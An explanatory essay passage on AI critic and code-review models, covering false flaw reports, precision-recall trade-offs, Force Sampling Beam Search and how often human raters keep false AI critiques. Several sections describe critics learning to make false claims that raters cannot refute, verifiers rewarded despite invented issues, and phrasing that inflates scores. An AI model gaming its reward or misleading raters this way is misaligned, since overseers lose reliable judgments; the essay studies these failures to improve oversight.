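Half of the flags are right when 20% of the answers are flawed. To bring that share back to 80% when only 5% are flawed, the critic would have to flag about 1% of sound answers instead of 20%. These figures can overstate the critic's accuracy because they count any flag on a flawed answer as right, even if the critic reports a flaw that isn't there.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had marked as "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT's flags were therefore a useful guide to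 overlooked problems, but raters judged that about three quarters of them did not point to a substantial one.

A high proportion of flawed answers in training could also make a critic quicker to report flaws, but CriticGPT is not good evidence for this. Without the search procedure, its critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs were much more precise than ChatGPT's but missed more. The contractors' instructions to prefer accurate critiques without nitpicks may explain this caution.

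### Rewards from raters who cannot always check

Those instructions work only if the contractor can recognize a false comment. A contractor who cannot refute an obscure claim may rank the critique highly. The reward model then learns to reward such claims, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to make more of them. Training discourages obviously false comments, so the false comments that remain may be the ones raters find hardest to catch.

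Planted bugs solve only part of this problem, because the contractor still has to check every other comment in the critique. McAleese and colleagues had a more experienced person review a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered answers, and these were much worse at finding both planted and naturally occurring bugs. GPT-4 judged this comparison in place of human raters. They suspect that contractors disagreed more without a known bug to refer to, and that the inconsistent rankings produced a worse reward model. Adding more sound answers to the training data would make it more like real use but, if they are right, would also make the raters' judgments less reliable.

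A reward that ignores the comments leaves even more room for invented flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, which they call a verifier, to check mathematical proofs. It lists the issues it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, its reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's, so a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 earned the full reward even if it had invented every issue on its list.

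### Missing context

Critics also report false flaws because they lack information that would rule those flaws out. Suppose a programmer changes a line so that it divides by the number of customers. A critic given only this change may warn that the program will crash when there are no customers. The warning is wrong if another file already handles that case.

Trębacz and colleagues had people judge the comments of several AI reviewers on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the change itself, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, whereas a reviewer that is simply more cautious usually misses more problems. GPT-5-Codex, a version with extra training for code review, was even less likely to make incorrect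 or unimportant comments. Because GPT-5 was given repository access and the ability to run code together, the comparison does not show how much each helped.

A critic may also have to guess what the author intended. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an automated check used during training can avoid this because it can have extra information about the task. They accept an over-sensitive check there because they want to catch as many mistakes as possible. A reviewer for working programmers often has an incomplete description of the task and has to avoid false alarms, so they train it separately. Reusing a training check as a reviewer would carry over its false alarms.

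The AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study had the entire paper but still wrongly claimed that things were missing from it. Kim and colleagues blame the way these systems handle long documents. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the system replaced earlier parts with the model's own summary, which left out details. The reviewers also lacked context that was not in any file. For example, GPT-5.2 had no document explaining that nobody expects CERN groups to publish their internal calibration data.

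More information about the task can occasionally make a reviewer slightly worse. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had AI reviewers look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Two weaker models scored two to three points higher on F1 when they did not see the original request, and the strongest scored about the same either way. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

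### Checking critiques before a person sees them

One response to all of these problems is to have a checker review each comment before anyone reads it. The checker receives a specific claim and can reject it, so it isn't pushed to find a flaw. Real flaws are also more common among the claims it reviews than among the answers the critic reviews. In the example where 5% of answers are flawed, 17% of the critic's flags are right.

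Suppose the checker removes three quarters of the false flags and a tenth of the correct ones. On average, 3.6 of the 4 correct flags and 4.75 of the 19 false ones remain, so the share of correct flags rises from 17% to 43%. More than half of the remaining flags are still false. The example also assumes that the checker notices mistakes the critic missed. If both lack the same file or the same knowledge of the field, the checker will pass the critic's false flags.

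Saunders and colleagues trained their 2022 model to predict whether a rater would call a criticism helpful, and they used the predicted probability as a helpfulness score. In their experiment, raters saw the model's criticisms ranked by this score, with the score displayed. When the model revised its answers, using a criticism seemed to work better than revising without one only if the researchers had first picked the highest-scoring criticism out of several.

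But the score favors nitpicks, because even a trivial correction can earn the "helpful" label. A spelling correction almost certainly will, while a claim that a summary gets the plot wrong may be false. Sorting by the chance of a "helpful" label therefore tends to put safe, trivial criticisms above riskier and more important ones. Training the score on the stricter "clearly helpful" label, or weighting it by severity, would reduce this tendency.

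Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade their verifier's reports on proofs by whether the issues it raised existed and whether they justified its score. They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade. A report with the right score but invented issues could then receive no reward. On proofs held back from training, the average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied both the rewards and these grades, so part of the gain may come from reports that it grades higher but that are no more truthful.

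They later used repeated checks to label new proofs automatically. The verifier produced several reports on each proof, and a report of an issue counted only if a majority of several meta-verifications confirmed it. A proof received a low score if enough confirmed reports supported that score, and a score of 1 if no report of an issue survived. The researchers discarded unclear cases or passed them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labeling, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment. Proofs are a favorable case, though, because a proof usually contains everything a checker needs, while the facts that would refute a comment on a program or a scientific paper may lie elsewhere.

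Repeating a review can make it less precise. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 30 pieces of work, each with five planted errors, under different conditions. A single review matched an average of 2.64 planted errors and reported 5.23 unmatched problems. In another condition, the reviewer asked questions, received answers from a separate session and then reviewed the work again. The two rounds together matched 3.03 errors and reported 8.47 unmatched problems, an increase of 62%. Precision fell from 0.30 to 0.20.

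Song's explanation is "false positive pressure". Once the first round has found the easier errors, a reviewer that has to report something new makes up speculative problems. In one case, a second round produced seven new findings, of which one was genuine. The others included style suggestions and unlikely hypothetical cases. A critic that has to criticize a perfect answer has the same weakness. Song's counts exaggerate the problem, however, because they treat real flaws that nobody planted as false positives, and the reviewed work came from an AI model and probably had such flaws.

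Song also no longer relies on the conclusions of the earlier reports and instead recomputes the results from the individual sessions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song excluded one run after an audit of related review sessions found that most of the run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. The audit did not include the repeated-review sessions, so it neither supports nor undermines the 62% figure.

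A checker can also fail by agreeing with everything. In a small pilot in *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave a second copy of the model the first copy's findings and reasoning, and asked it to confirm or reject each finding. It confirmed all 15, and so did a third copy. The original review had an F1 score of 0.329 on three pieces of work with 15 planted errors, so only about five of its findings can have matched a planted error. Some of the other ten may have been real flaws, but a useful checker would probably have rejected at least a few. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier also saw the findings it was judging, but unlike Song's checker, it had learned from experts' grades, including low ones.

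Telling AI reviewers to be careful does not seem to be enough either. In Kim and colleagues' study, the reviewers' to-do list included an item, marked "Very Important", to check that each criticism was correct and significant. Experts still judged 13% to 17% of the resulting criticisms to be incorrect.

Using a different model as the checker may help, since different models make partly different mistakes. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Song did not test whether one model could catch the other's false criticisms, and some evidence suggests it would miss many of them. In a comparison Song cites, two language models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper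 from different reviewers and found that the two criticisms matched in 20.9% of pairs from AI reviewers and 3.4% of pairs from human reviewers. Some of this agreement is about real flaws, but two AI reviewers can also make the same false criticism.

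## How catching more flaws brings more false ones

Most ways of reducing false comments also hold back some correct ones. In their work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques listing more problems were more likely to include a particular bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. Among the models they compared, those that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones.

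### The effect of length alone

This happens partly because a critic that writes more comments is more likely both to catch a given flaw and to include a false one, even if its precision stays the same. Suppose that each comment has a 20% chance of describing the worst flaw in a program, independently of the others. Four comments will then include that flaw 59% of the time, and seven comments 79% of the time. If each comment also has a 10% chance of being spurious, a critique of four has a 34% chance of containing at least one spurious comment, and a critique of seven has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷).

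A critic could therefore get better marks on nitpicks and fake problems in CriticGPT's rating form just by writing less. The invented critics below show how misleading these marks can be.

| | Chance that a comment is spurious | Comments per critique | Chance that a critique has a spurious comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 15% | 2 | 28% |
| Critic B | 10% | 4 | 34% |
| Critic B, writing more | 10% | 7 | 52% |
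| Critic C | 5% | 7 | 30% |

Critic A has the best score in the last column but the least reliable comments. A fairer comparison would count individual spurious comments or compare critiques of the same length. If we know only the share s of critiques with at least one spurious comment, and each critique has n comments, the chance that any one comment is spurious is 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n). With seven comments per critique and a share of 52%, this gives back the 10%. The estimate is too low if spurious comments cluster in a few critiques, because a critique with five of them counts the same as a critique with one.

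DoorDash, the food delivery company, found a nearly pure example of the length effect when it ran AI reviewers on 105 of its past code changes. GPT-5.5 alone reported 200 problems, of which 164 were real. The company's own system, in which one Claude model marks suspicious places and another investigates them, reported 611, of which 504 were real. Precision was about 82% for both, but DoorDash's system produced 107 false findings, about one per code change, while GPT-5.5 produced 36, about one for every three changes.

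The longer reviews found many more real problems, but mostly minor ones. DoorDash's system caught 51.4% of the low-severity problems, while GPT-5.5 caught 4.2%. Of the 176 problems with high or critical severity, DoorDash's system caught 52.8% and GPT-5.5 caught 51.7%. DoorDash's system did better on the critical problems and worse on the high-severity ones. An engineer who cared only about serious problems would have read three times as many findings for a net gain of about two problems. The two systems used different models, so length does not explain every difference between them.

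Precision often falls as well, as it did in Song's repeated reviews, because the later comments are more doubtful. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared two of Anthropic's models on 150 code reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 148 findings, 80 of them correct, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made 199, 92 of them correct. Haiku's 51 additional findings yielded only 12 more correct ones, or 24%, compared with 54% for Sonnet's findings. Haiku found more bugs overall, but Sonnet scored higher on a combined measure that gave severe bugs more weight.

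These comparisons mix three effects. A critic can write more comments of the same quality, as DoorDash's system roughly did. It can add comments that are worse than its first ones. It can also get better at telling real flaws from false ones, which is the only change that improves precision without catching fewer real flaws.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues wanted to control how many problems CriticGPT reported without retraining it each time. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic write many versions of its critique when it reviews an answer, including some longer than it would otherwise have written. The method then picks one using scores from a reward model trained to predict raters' overall rankings of critiques.

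Each of CriticGPT's comments begins with a passage quoted from the answer, so the number of quoted passages is also the number of comments. The search works as follows:

1. The search program writes the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. The program samples four different continuations, each a full critique.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
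3. The program deletes the signal that ended each of these two critiques, along with the last paragraph if it has no quotation in it. It then opens a new quotation, so the critic has to make another comment, and samples four continuations of each critique. This gives eight new critiques.
4. The program keeps the best two of the eight and repeats the third step, until it has completed four rounds in all.
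5. Out of all the critiques from all four rounds, the program chooses the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, so the program chooses among 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates. "Beam search" means extending only the few best candidates at each round, and "force sampling" refers to the forced quotations. Deleting the last paragraph removes closing remarks such as "These issues must be addressed," which would otherwise be in the middle of the critique.

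The length modifier is a number that the researchers set. It is the amount of reward-model score that the program will give up for one more comment. Suppose that the search has produced three critiques worth considering, with these invented scores:

| | Quoted passages | Reward-model score | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.3 | Total, modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 2 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 2.1 | 2.7 |
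| Medium critique | 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | **2.3** | 3.5 |
| Long critique | 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | **3.6** |

With a modifier of 0.1, the short critique wins. The medium critique has two more comments but scores 0.4 lower, so it beats the short one when the modifier is above 0.2. The long critique's fifth comment lowers its score by another 0.5, perhaps because the reward model rates that comment as a nitpick, so the long critique wins only when the modifier is above 0.5.

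The program uses only the reward-model score to decide which critiques to extend and applies the modifier at the last step, so the same 28 candidates can supply a short critique or a long one. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, matched to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths the search produced. CriticGPT's critiques then averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages, respectively. Results reported for CriticGPT usually refer to the third setting.

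### CriticGPT's results on naturally occurring bugs

To compare these settings, the researchers had raters score critiques of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, using answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. If a rater scored one critique of an answer higher for comprehensiveness than another, the first won that comparison. The researchers turned these wins into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. They did the same for avoiding hallucinations and nitpicks, which they combined into one measure.

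As the modifier rose and the average critique went from two quoted passages to five, raters found CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive but also more likely to contain something spurious. None of the four settings was best on both measures.

CriticGPT without the search was more precise than ChatGPT but sometimes less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues suggest that this was because its training made it more conservative and used less computation than ChatGPT's. They also found that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the bugs contractors planted for its training. It may omit such errors even when they are obvious, so these omissions have little to do with caution.

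To make a fairer comparison, the researchers trained another version of ChatGPT with about as much computation as CriticGPT. CriticGPT without the search beat this version on both measures, so training on critiques had improved the critic rather than only making it raise fewer problems. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match CriticGPT on planted bugs.

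The researchers also tried the search on ChatGPT, using their reward model for critiques. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, averaging four to seven quoted passages depending on the setting, but never reached high precision. The search can only choose among critiques that the model is able to write, and CriticGPT had learned to write more precise ones.

Raters also judged whether each critique contained a hallucinated bug, and whether it contained either a hallucinated bug or a nitpick. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT's critiques, followed by CriticGPT's, then those that contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help, and then those that contractors wrote alone. McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT's rate was substantially lower than ChatGPT's but still "quite high" in absolute terms. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between catching bugs and reporting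 false ones than models alone, because they could delete CriticGPT's comments.

Raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques overall. On naturally occurring bugs, they chose them over human critiques 62.8% of the time and over ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The preference over ChatGPT fits the frontier, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* attributes it partly to CriticGPT's fewer nitpicks and hallucinations. But raters also preferred CriticGPT to humans, whose critiques had fewer of both. Although they were instructed to avoid nitpicks, raters seem to have forgiven spurious comments in critiques that found more bugs. On planted bugs, which are more severe and harder for people to spot, they preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

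The reward model's scores can also help decide which answers to review first. The researchers found that starting with the answers whose CriticGPT critiques scored highest raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinations among the answers reviewed. But if raters never reach the remaining answers, any flaws in those answers stay hidden, and a chart of critique quality would not include them.

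### Later critics

In 2025, OpenAI published a similar frontier for the code reviewer it uses on its own software. Trębacz and colleagues moved the reviewer along this frontier by changing its written instructions, as the length modifier did for CriticGPT. When told to report as many findings as possible, the reviewer found more real bugs and raised more false alarms than when told to report only the most serious and certain problems. GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specially for programming, moved the whole frontier by doing better than GPT-5 on both measures when it had access to the repository and other supporting software.

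Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *PaperCritic* by training a small open model to review machine learning papers, then training it again with parts of its reward removed. The full reward covered both precision and recall. A comment counted toward precision only if its premises were correct and it raised at least a moderate concern about one of the paper's main claims, so nitpicks and hallucinated flaws both lowered the score. Recall was the share of known good criticisms that the review covered.

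| Reward during training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 11.3% | 29.6% |
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Without the reward for coverage | 65.0% | 10.3% |
| Without the reward for correct premises | 13.1% | 53.0% |

Without a reward for coverage, the model learned to make safe comments and missed nearly everything else. Removing the reward for correct premises instead raised its coverage of the known criticisms only slightly, from 51.4% with the full reward to 53.0%, while its precision fell by 34 points. A critic can therefore be far from the best available trade-off between coverage and precision, making many false comments that it could drop while losing few real ones.

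The original model and the fully trained one both wrote about eight comments per review, so the fourfold gain in precision did not come from writing fewer comments. The trained model's comments were about 50% longer. Using GPT-5.4 as the grader could have favored the trained model, because GPT-5.4's judgments were also used to train the reward model to recognize correct premises. However, a different grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the trained model almost the same precision and recall.

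Some of the improvement may come from phrasing. The share of the critic's comments containing the words "can you" rose from zero at the previous stage of training to 71.9% after reinforcement learning. One such comment might request evidence that some adversarial examples lie where a paper claims they do. Comments with this phrase were correct 15.5 percentage points more often. A request is hard to get wrong because it does not assert that the evidence would go against the paper. Authors may find such requests useful, but a rater deciding whether an answer is flawed learns less from a question than from a claim.

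Commercial code reviewers also spread out along a frontier. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, compared 15 of them on public code changes and counted a suggestion as useful if the developer then made a matching change. Tools that commented more freely covered more of the issues that developers fixed, but developers ignored a larger share of their suggestions. Greptile was second on precision, at 72.6%, and outside the top five on recall. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 49.9%, and was outside the top five on precision. Cubic Dev AI had the highest precision, at 75.5%, and came third on recall, at 46.6%, so it did better than most of its competitors on both. (Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks, one of them Greptile.)

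*OpenCodeReview* (2026) found wider differences when it checked 12 configurations of AI reviewers against a list of 1,505 known comments. Anthropic's Claude Code, run with two different models, found 23% to 29% of the comments, but its precision was only 7% to 8%. The paper's own system, which reconsiders its comments in a separate step, had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%. Claude Code with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a precision of 16% and a recall of 13%. It was less precise than every version of the paper's system, and its recall was near the bottom of that system's range, so its lower precision did not come with higher recall.

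### Raters judged both sides of the trade-off

CriticGPT's frontier chart counts only the false flaws that raters recognized, so a critic that misleads raters more can look better on it. Suppose that two critics each hallucinate a flaw in 20 of every 100 critiques. The first critic's false flaws are clumsy and raters recognize 18 of them, while the second's are plausible and raters recognize 8. The chart would show the second critic hallucinating less than half as often as the first, even though both hallucinate equally often and raters believe 12 of the second critic's false flaws and only 2 of the first's.

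A convincing false flaw could also affect how comprehensive other critiques seem. Raters judged comprehensiveness by deciding whether a critique had missed any clear and severe problem, while looking at four critiques of the same answer. If one critique reports a serious bug that isn't there and the rater believes it, the other three will seem to have missed it. The written description of the known bug helps raters with only part of this judgment.

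The search may add to the problem because it picks the highest-scoring of 28 candidates, and a critique can score high either because it is good or because the reward model failed to penalize a mistake in it. Having more candidates makes it more likely that at least one has an inflated score. McAleese and colleagues showed that raters saw fewer spurious comments at a given level of comprehensiveness, but they did not test whether the remaining spurious comments were harder to recognize.

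Even experienced raters sometimes mark correct comments as false. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced software engineers judged the comments of OpenAI's code reviewer. In a talk on the work of Trębacz and colleagues, Trębacz said that even these engineers found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found out only after an hour of close work that it was right. Raters who did not spend that hour would have counted those comments as false alarms. This error most lowers the ratings of critics that find obscure bugs, which are also the bugs that raters most need help with.

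CriticGPT's frontier also doesn't show how many false comments a rater would see at each setting, because Elo ratings only compare critics with one another. It doesn't show how many spurious comments longer critiques add to correct answers either, because every answer behind it contained a known bug. For this reason, DoorDash included code changes with almost no real problems in its test.

Researchers can avoid relying on raters' impressions by checking comments against a fixed list of known flaws, but such lists are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues used a list of 136 flaws in 50 code changes. Tools from at least three makers agreed on 41 concerns that were not on the list, and each time someone reviewed the same changes again, they found real problems that earlier reviews had missed. A correct comment about an unlisted flaw counts as false, which makes precision look too low. Recall looks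 too high because no tool is penalized for missing an unlisted flaw.

Zhang and colleagues point out that judging the tools by developers' behavior counts a suggestion that a developer valued but did not act on as wrong, and leaves out issues that both the developer and the tool missed. The choice of measure also changes which kind of error the tools seem prone to. Their precision was on average about 1.5 times their recall when judged by what developers fixed, which makes them look cautious, but about 0.8 times their recall when judged by the experts' list, which makes them look too ready to comment.

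## How often raters kept false critiques in OpenAI's two experiments

In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI researchers gave raters AI-written comments to use or discard. Neither project measured how often raters accepted a false comment, but the published figures allow rough estimates.

### Eight comments and a button

In the 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list as many different flaws as they could in a summary that answered a question about a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each question had three summaries. OpenAI's best model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six raters who had not seen the text before each reviewed one summary, either with or without AI help, so that together they covered all six conditions.

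Raters with help saw up to eight comments from the critic model, ranked by its helpfulness score. They could click a button to copy a comment into their own list and edit it there. Raters could take as long as they liked. They were told to find every flaw at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the text as they needed.

Raters with the model's help listed about 50% more flaws than raters without it, and most of the flaws on their lists came from the model. They edited 15.3% of the comments they adopted. The rest may have needed no changes, or raters may not have looked at them closely.

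The number of model comments that raters adopted was about the same as the number of flaws that raters without help found. If a rater without help listed ten flaws across several summaries, a rater with help would list about fifteen, ten of them from the model. Raters with help wrote only about half as many comments of their own. Some may have written fewer because the model had already made their points, and others because they had stopped looking.

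An earlier test varied the number of comments on display:

| Comments shown | Flaws listed per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

The first four comments added 0.32 flaws per summary and the next four added 0.25. Raters who saw eight comments took as long as raters who saw none, so they had at most about 47 seconds to check each comment. That is enough time to confirm that a summary leaves out a named detail, but may not be enough to establish that a long text never mentions something.

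Help also made raters harsher. They found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Some of that change was deserved, since raters with help found more major and critical errors as well as minor ones. But minor flaws increased the most, and the largest increase was in complaints that a summary had left something out. Any summary leaves things out, so these complaints are usually true and often trivial. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws raters listed with help were unimportant or nitpicky.

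Training depends mostly on which answers score higher than others, so false or trivial comments do harm when they lower the ratings of good answers more than those of bad ones, but not when they lower all ratings equally.

### Checking the lists against planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues used the deliberately misleading summaries to check how many of the listed flaws were real. The people who wrote these summaries had tried to plant flaws that were severe and clearly wrong but took a long time to find, such as a contradiction of something the text only implies, and had written down the flaw they planted. They then read the other raters' lists and judged whether each list included the planted flaw and whether each comment was valid.

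The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures. Dividing the number of valid comments by their share of all comments gives the total, and subtracting the valid comments from that total gives the number of invalid ones.

| Per misleading summary | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of comments that were valid | 73% | 71% |
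| Valid comments | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| All comments (calculated) | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Invalid comments (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The share of valid comments hardly changed, which Saunders and colleagues present as reassuring. This rules out the worst case, in which all the additional comments were mistakes. But raters listed more comments in total, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%, from 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. About a third of the additional comments were invalid. These calculated figures are rough, because the counts of valid comments each have a standard error of 0.07 to 0.09.

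The number of valid and novel comments rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, which is within the margin of error. The clearest benefit was that raters found the planted flaw more often.

The check does not show how often raters accepted the false comments they saw, because the researchers did not report how many of the displayed comments were false. Their paper does include ten randomly chosen summaries with 70 comments from the model, of which raters marked 31 as unhelpful, or about three per summary. If the misleading summaries had as many unhelpful comments, and if all 0.39 invalid comments per summary came from the model, raters adopted about one unhelpful comment in eight.

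This estimate could be too high or too low. Raters without help also listed invalid comments, so some of the 0.39 were probably the raters' own, which would make the true rate lower. But the 31 unhelpful comments include vague ones that few raters would want to adopt, so the rate for specific and plausible false claims could be higher.

Every summary in this check had a flaw, so a rater who assumed that something was wrong was always right. The check therefore didn't test how raters respond to a false comment on a sound answer, which is the case that matters most for training. If raters made as many invalid comments on sound summaries, up to 39 in 100 of those summaries would wrongly lose their perfect rating with help, compared with up to 23 in 100 without it. Nobody made the same check on the honest summaries or on the model's summaries, where the ratings fell. Saunders and colleagues list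 this as a limitation, noting that misleading critiques of good answers may look the same as good critiques of poor ones.

The experiment was also an easy test. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) says that people understand this kind of summarizing quite well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The critic had also learned from comments by the same pool of raters, so Saunders and colleagues thought it was unlikely to write a comment that none of them would have written. A more capable critic could make false claims that are harder to check than a person's usual mistakes.

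### Comments that raters adopted

The paper includes ten questions from the experiment, chosen at random from those where raters with help adopted at least one comment on each of the three summaries. The model gave 20 of the 38 adopted comments a helpfulness score below 0.5, including 10 below 0.25, so raters often adopted comments that the model had predicted they would reject. A low score does not prove that a comment is wrong, since raters elsewhere marked comments with scores below 0.2 as helpful.

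Some of the adopted comments correctly identified errors. One honest summary placed two coworkers at a "court". A rater without help gave it 7 out of 7, while a rater with help adopted the comment that they worked at a golf course and gave it 5. Raters also improved vague comments. One rater adopted the model's comment "The answer is incorrect" and added what had happened in the story.

Other adopted comments were nitpicks that seem to have lowered the summary's score. For a question about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, a rater without help gave the model's summary 7 out of 7. A rater with help adopted a comment that the summary did not call the Treasury the government's finance department, rated this a medium flaw and gave the summary 5. The model had given the comment a score of 0.17.

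At least one critique that a rater adopted was clearly wrong. The question was what a story says about a blonde woman in an elevator and an old man. The model's critique was that the woman's appearance "is not relevant to the question", but her appearance is part of what the story says about her. The critique had a score of 0.05, and a rater adopted it as a medium flaw. Another rater, working without help on a different summary of the same story, criticized that summary for leaving out her hair color.

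An adopted comment can also be partly right. One misleading summary said that a ministry in Azerbaijan prevents crimes by "the judges and ministry staff", and the planted error was the mention of judges. A rater adopted a comment saying that the ministry was responsible for neither group. According to the honest summary, the ministry does deal with offenses by its own staff. If so, the comment identified the planted error but added a new one, and it would still count as finding the planted error.

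Help may sometimes have made a rater too lenient. For one question, the model's answer was blank although the text contained the information. A rater without help called this a critical failure and gave it 2 out of 7. A rater with help adopted a comment that the answer had omitted a rabbi's ruling, rated the omission medium and gave the blank answer 5. These were different people, so the comment may not explain the gap, but it could have focused the second rater on one missing detail and away from the lack of any answer.

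### Comments that stay unless someone deletes them

In McAleese and colleagues' 2024 CriticGPT experiment, contractors who reviewed code with help wrote their critiques in a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, edit or delete each comment, or add new ones. Comments therefore stayed in by default, whereas in the 2022 experiment they were left out unless the rater acted to include them.

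Contractors often left the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited comments or added their own. The frequent deletions show that they were not simply accepting whatever the model wrote. The unchanged comments are harder to interpret, because a contractor may have confirmed the problem by running the code or may have kept the comment because it seemed plausible.

Critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help had a rate of spurious comments between CriticGPT's own and that of contractors working alone. This means the contractors deleted some of CriticGPT's spurious comments and kept others. If they had deleted all of them, their rate would have been close to that of contractors working alone, and if they had kept all of them, it would have been at least as high as CriticGPT's.

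Invented numbers can illustrate what such a result implies. Suppose that a spurious comment appears in 50% of CriticGPT's critiques, 15% of critiques by people alone and 35% of critiques by people with CriticGPT's help. Contractors with help wrote few comments of their own, so those comments probably account for at most 15 of the 35 percentage points. Comments kept from CriticGPT would then account for 20 to 35 points, which means that 40% to 70% of the critiques that started with a spurious comment still had one when the contractor finished.

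The published rates probably overstate how well the contractors filtered out false comments, because the people who rated the critiques came from the same pool as those who edited them. A false comment that convinced the editor may also have convinced the rater, who would then not have counted it as false.

Deleting comments also did not make raters prefer the critiques more often. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred critiques by contractors with CriticGPT's help to critiques by contractors alone 60.4% of the time, about the same as the 62.8% for CriticGPT's unedited critiques. OpenAI's announcement describes the 60.4% as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time. The figure measures which critique another contractor preferred, and that contractor could have missed false comments in it.

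In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that "sometimes trainers make labeling mistakes after seeing those hallucinations," its most direct statement on the subject. It did not report how often this happened. OpenAI was then starting to build critics like CriticGPT into the process that produces its training data.

### Planting false marks

Researchers can measure how often people keep false comments by planting some and counting how many remain. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google did this with translations in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). They studied a rating method in which professional translators mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. The marks resemble a critic's comments without the explanations. In a second round, a translator received a translation that was already marked and could delete, change or add marks, much like the contractors who edited CriticGPT's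 critiques. The translators did not know whether the marks came from themselves, a colleague or a machine.

The researchers chose one document for each of two language pairs and added false error marks to its translations. Each false mark covered one or two words, or parts of words, that none of three earlier translators had marked, and had a random error type and the label "major". The researchers mixed the false marks with real ones by the translator who had marked the most errors, so that they would stand out less.

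| What translators did with the false marks | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed them | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept them unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

Riley and colleagues had expected the last row to be close to zero. Counting marks that the translator changed but still treated as errors of some kind, about 18% and 29% of the false marks survived. The translators were clearly using judgment, since on other documents they kept 62% and 67% of a colleague's marks unchanged. A few false marks may have landed on real errors that all three earlier translators had missed, though the researchers labeled the false marks "major" to make this unlikely.

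The median translator kept 8.8% of the false marks in Chinese-to-English translation and 13.5% in English-to-German, but one translator kept 78.8%. An average acceptance rate can therefore combine many people who make occasional mistakes with one or two who accept nearly everything. OpenAI did not publish rates for individual raters in either experiment. Individual rates matter for training because a rater who accepts nearly every false comment produces consistent errors instead of scattered ones.

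These results don't directly estimate how often raters accept false critiques from AI. Professional translators who do this work regularly should notice a random error label on a random word more easily than raters would notice a plausible false claim about an unfamiliar code library. The same study found that translators agreed better with carefully reviewed ratings when they started from an AI system's marks than when they started from scratch. Ratings can therefore improve overall even if some false marks survive.

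### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

OpenAI's best evidence about answers that might be sound comes from McAleese and colleagues, who had CriticGPT review "flawless" ChatGPT answers. Contractors who read its critiques substantially downgraded 24% of the answers it flagged, while second raters without critiques did the same to 6% of "flawless" answers.

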